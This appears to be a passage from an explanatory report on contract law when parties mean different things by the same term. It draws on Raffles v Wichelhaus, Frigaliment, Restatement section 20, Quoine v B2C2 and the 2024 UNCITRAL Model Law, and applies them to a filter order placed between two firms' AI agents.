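*Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, decided by England's Court of Exchequer in 1864, concerned a sale of 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships named *Peerless* had sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller offered cotton from the December ship, and the buyers refused it because they had meant the October one.

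The seller's lawyer argued that cotton from any ship called *Peerless* would do, since naming the ship meant only that the contract would end if the vessel was lost. Chief Baron Pollock, one of the judges, compared this with buying goods in one warehouse and receiving similar goods from another. The buyers' lawyer argued that once it was clear that two ships had that name, evidence could show that each side had meant a different one, in which case there was no binding contract. The court stopped the lawyer there and ruled for the buyers without giving reasons.

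Nobody had proved what either side meant. The seller had used a *demurrer*, which accepts the other side's facts for the sake of argument but denies that they amount to a defence. The court decided only that the buyers' account, if true, was a defence to the claim.

In *Frigaliment*, Judge Friendly reached the opposite outcome and held the buyer to the deal. The opinion quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that a contract depends on the parties "having said the same thing" and not on their having meant it. Friendly then looked for evidence of what "chicken" meant outside either firm's head:

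- Dictionaries gave both meanings, and witnesses from the poultry trade disagreed. One of the buyer's own witnesses wrote "broiler" in orders when that was what the witness wanted.
- The contract called for government-inspected birds, and the Department of Agriculture's regulations listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken.
- The seller testified that the buyer's representative, when asked what kind was wanted, had answered "any kind of chickens".
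- The buyer offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds at a time when broilers of that size cost 35 to 37 cents. It could not have expected the seller to take a loss.

Friendly concluded that the seller's belief matched an objective meaning of the word, and saw no need to decide what the buyer had believed. The buyer had to prove that the contract used "chicken" in the narrower sense, and it failed. If the filter buyer sued over the missing 3,600 filters, it would have to prove that "unit" meant a box, and it could lose if the evidence were evenly balanced.

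### Section 20 and the filter deal

American courts often consult the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that isn't itself a statute. Open Casebook's *Formation* reproduces section 20, which covers parties who attach "materially different meanings" to what they said. The outcome depends on what each party knew, or had reason to know, about the other's meaning. For the number of filters, it works like this:

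| At closing | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither firm knew or had reason to know the other's meaning | No agreement |
| Both firms knew, or both had reason to know | No agreement |
| Only the buyer had reason to know the supplier's meaning | 400 filters |
| Only the supplier had reason to know the buyer's meaning | 4,000 filters |

Actual knowledge outweighs a reason to know. If the supplier had seen the buyer's item list and realised that the buyer meant boxes, but had said nothing, and the buyer had suspected nothing, the supplier would owe 4,000 filters for 4,800 euros.

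Without such knowledge, the market price may decide whose reading prevails, much as it counted against the buyer in *Frigaliment*. If F7 filters normally sell for about 12 euros each, the buyer had reason to know that 12 euros would not buy ten, and the supplier had no reason to suspect a misunderstanding. The order would then be for 400 filters. If they normally sell for 1.20 euros each, the supplier should have wondered why anyone would pay 12, so the buyer's reading would probably prevail. If both prices are common for different grades of filter, perhaps neither firm had reason to know. In that case there would be no agreement, and the buyer could refuse the goods, as the cotton buyers did.

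The buyer's reading of the delivery date could prevail, however. The supplier presumably knows that many firms use calendar quarters, while the buyer had no reason to know that the supplier's financial year starts in February. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reproduces section 201, under which a court can apply the same test of knowledge to a single term. A court might therefore hold the firms to 400 filters at 12 euros each by 31 March, a deal neither had in mind. The delivery on 20 April would then be late, though it contained the right number of filters.

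A gap is less dangerous to a deal than a mismatch about quantity. *Formation* also includes section 2-204 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for American commerce, which says a sale with open terms can still bind the parties if they intended a contract and a court has a reasonably certain basis for a remedy. The filter order would probably still stand even if it didn't mention return freight.

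These rules are American, and another country's law may govern a contract between two firms that trade in euros. But the rules suggest what an auditor should collect besides the two readings. A catalogue the supplier sent before the negotiation, an earlier invoice that lists boxes, and price lists from the week of the deal could all show what a firm had reason to know. The rules also give a legal reason to disclose answers to both sides at once. If an auditor tells only the supplier about the boxes before the deal closes, the supplier gains knowledge that could bind it to the buyer's reading.

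### Deals made by software

It is harder to say what a firm knew when no person took part in the deal. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange.

In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to make a related change to the program that fetched prices from other exchanges and placed orders. The program stopped placing new orders, and few orders were left on the exchange. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the firm's software had too little market data.

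Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether. B2C2 received more than 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Four of the five judges sided with B2C2 on the contract claim. They held that the programs had formed valid contracts even though nobody knew in advance that the trades would happen. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges examined what B2C2's programmer knew from writing the program until the trades. They asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and had acted to exploit this. The evidence was that the programmer had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

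The majority also held that the two customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contracts.

Judge Mance dissented, arguing that a court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought if aware of the circumstances. B2C2's programmer had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance compared the case with a person who quotes a price per "pound" but means per "piece". Someone who knows the market will notice the wrong word. Mance saw no reason for a party to lose protection from such a mistake because computers made the deal.

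The filter deal resembles the pound-and-piece example because the firms differ over a term. But neither approach clearly helps the buyer. The buyer would probably fail the majority's test, because nobody at the supplier anticipated a customer who counted boxes. Mance's test would help only if the price looked absurd, and a reasonable trader wouldn't notice anything wrong with an order for 400 filters at the normal price of 12 euros each. The majority's test is also awkward to apply to language models, because their replies can vary and their developers didn't choose the price.

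### The Model Law and the rulings of 2026

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template that countries can enact, and UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide. It covers deterministic and non-deterministic systems, and three of its articles bear on the filter deal:

- Under article 5, a court can't reject a contract solely because no person reviewed what the software did.
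- Under article 7, the parties can agree whose action the software's output is. Otherwise it counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.
- Article 8 is optional. It prevents a party from relying on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the party knew this or should have known it.

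The two firms therefore couldn't escape the order by blaming their agents. Article 8 would give the buyer little help, because its agent was supposed to order 400 units and did. The buyer could argue that it never expected to order single filters, but it would also have to show that the supplier knew or should have known this, which is close to the question under section 20. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining what a party intended or knew when its software acted, but left the matter to judges, and the existing law of mistake continues to apply.

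Developments in 2026 have mostly concerned who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports a US appeals court's 4 August ruling in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. The court held that when customers sent Perplexity's agent to Amazon's website, the customers, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The case concerned computer-access law, but according to the law firm ZwillGen, the court also noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents.

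The legal scholar Deborah DeMott reaches a compatible view from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) explains that DeMott regards such software as an instrument that its user deploys, not as a legal agent of the user or the developer. On that view, the filter buyer presumably couldn't argue that its software had exceeded its authority, though it might argue that about a human purchasing agent.

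British guidance leaves the contract question open. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on AI Harms, dated 7 July (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026), excludes contract formation by AI, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* explains that, under existing English law, one side's mistake typically doesn't void a contract unless the other side knew about it. The firm adds that this rule is difficult to apply to autonomous systems because a court has to attribute the knowledge to somebody.

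None of these rulings or statements settles what happens when both firms' agents work as intended but mean different things by the same word. The firms can rely less on a future ruling by signing a framework contract before their agents start trading. It could name the catalogue that defines a "unit", set a calendar for "quarter", and let either side pause an order when an audit finds that the agents' answers differ. Quoine had warned on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found no contract term allowing it to cancel these trades on its own. The right to pause should therefore be in the contract that both firms sign.
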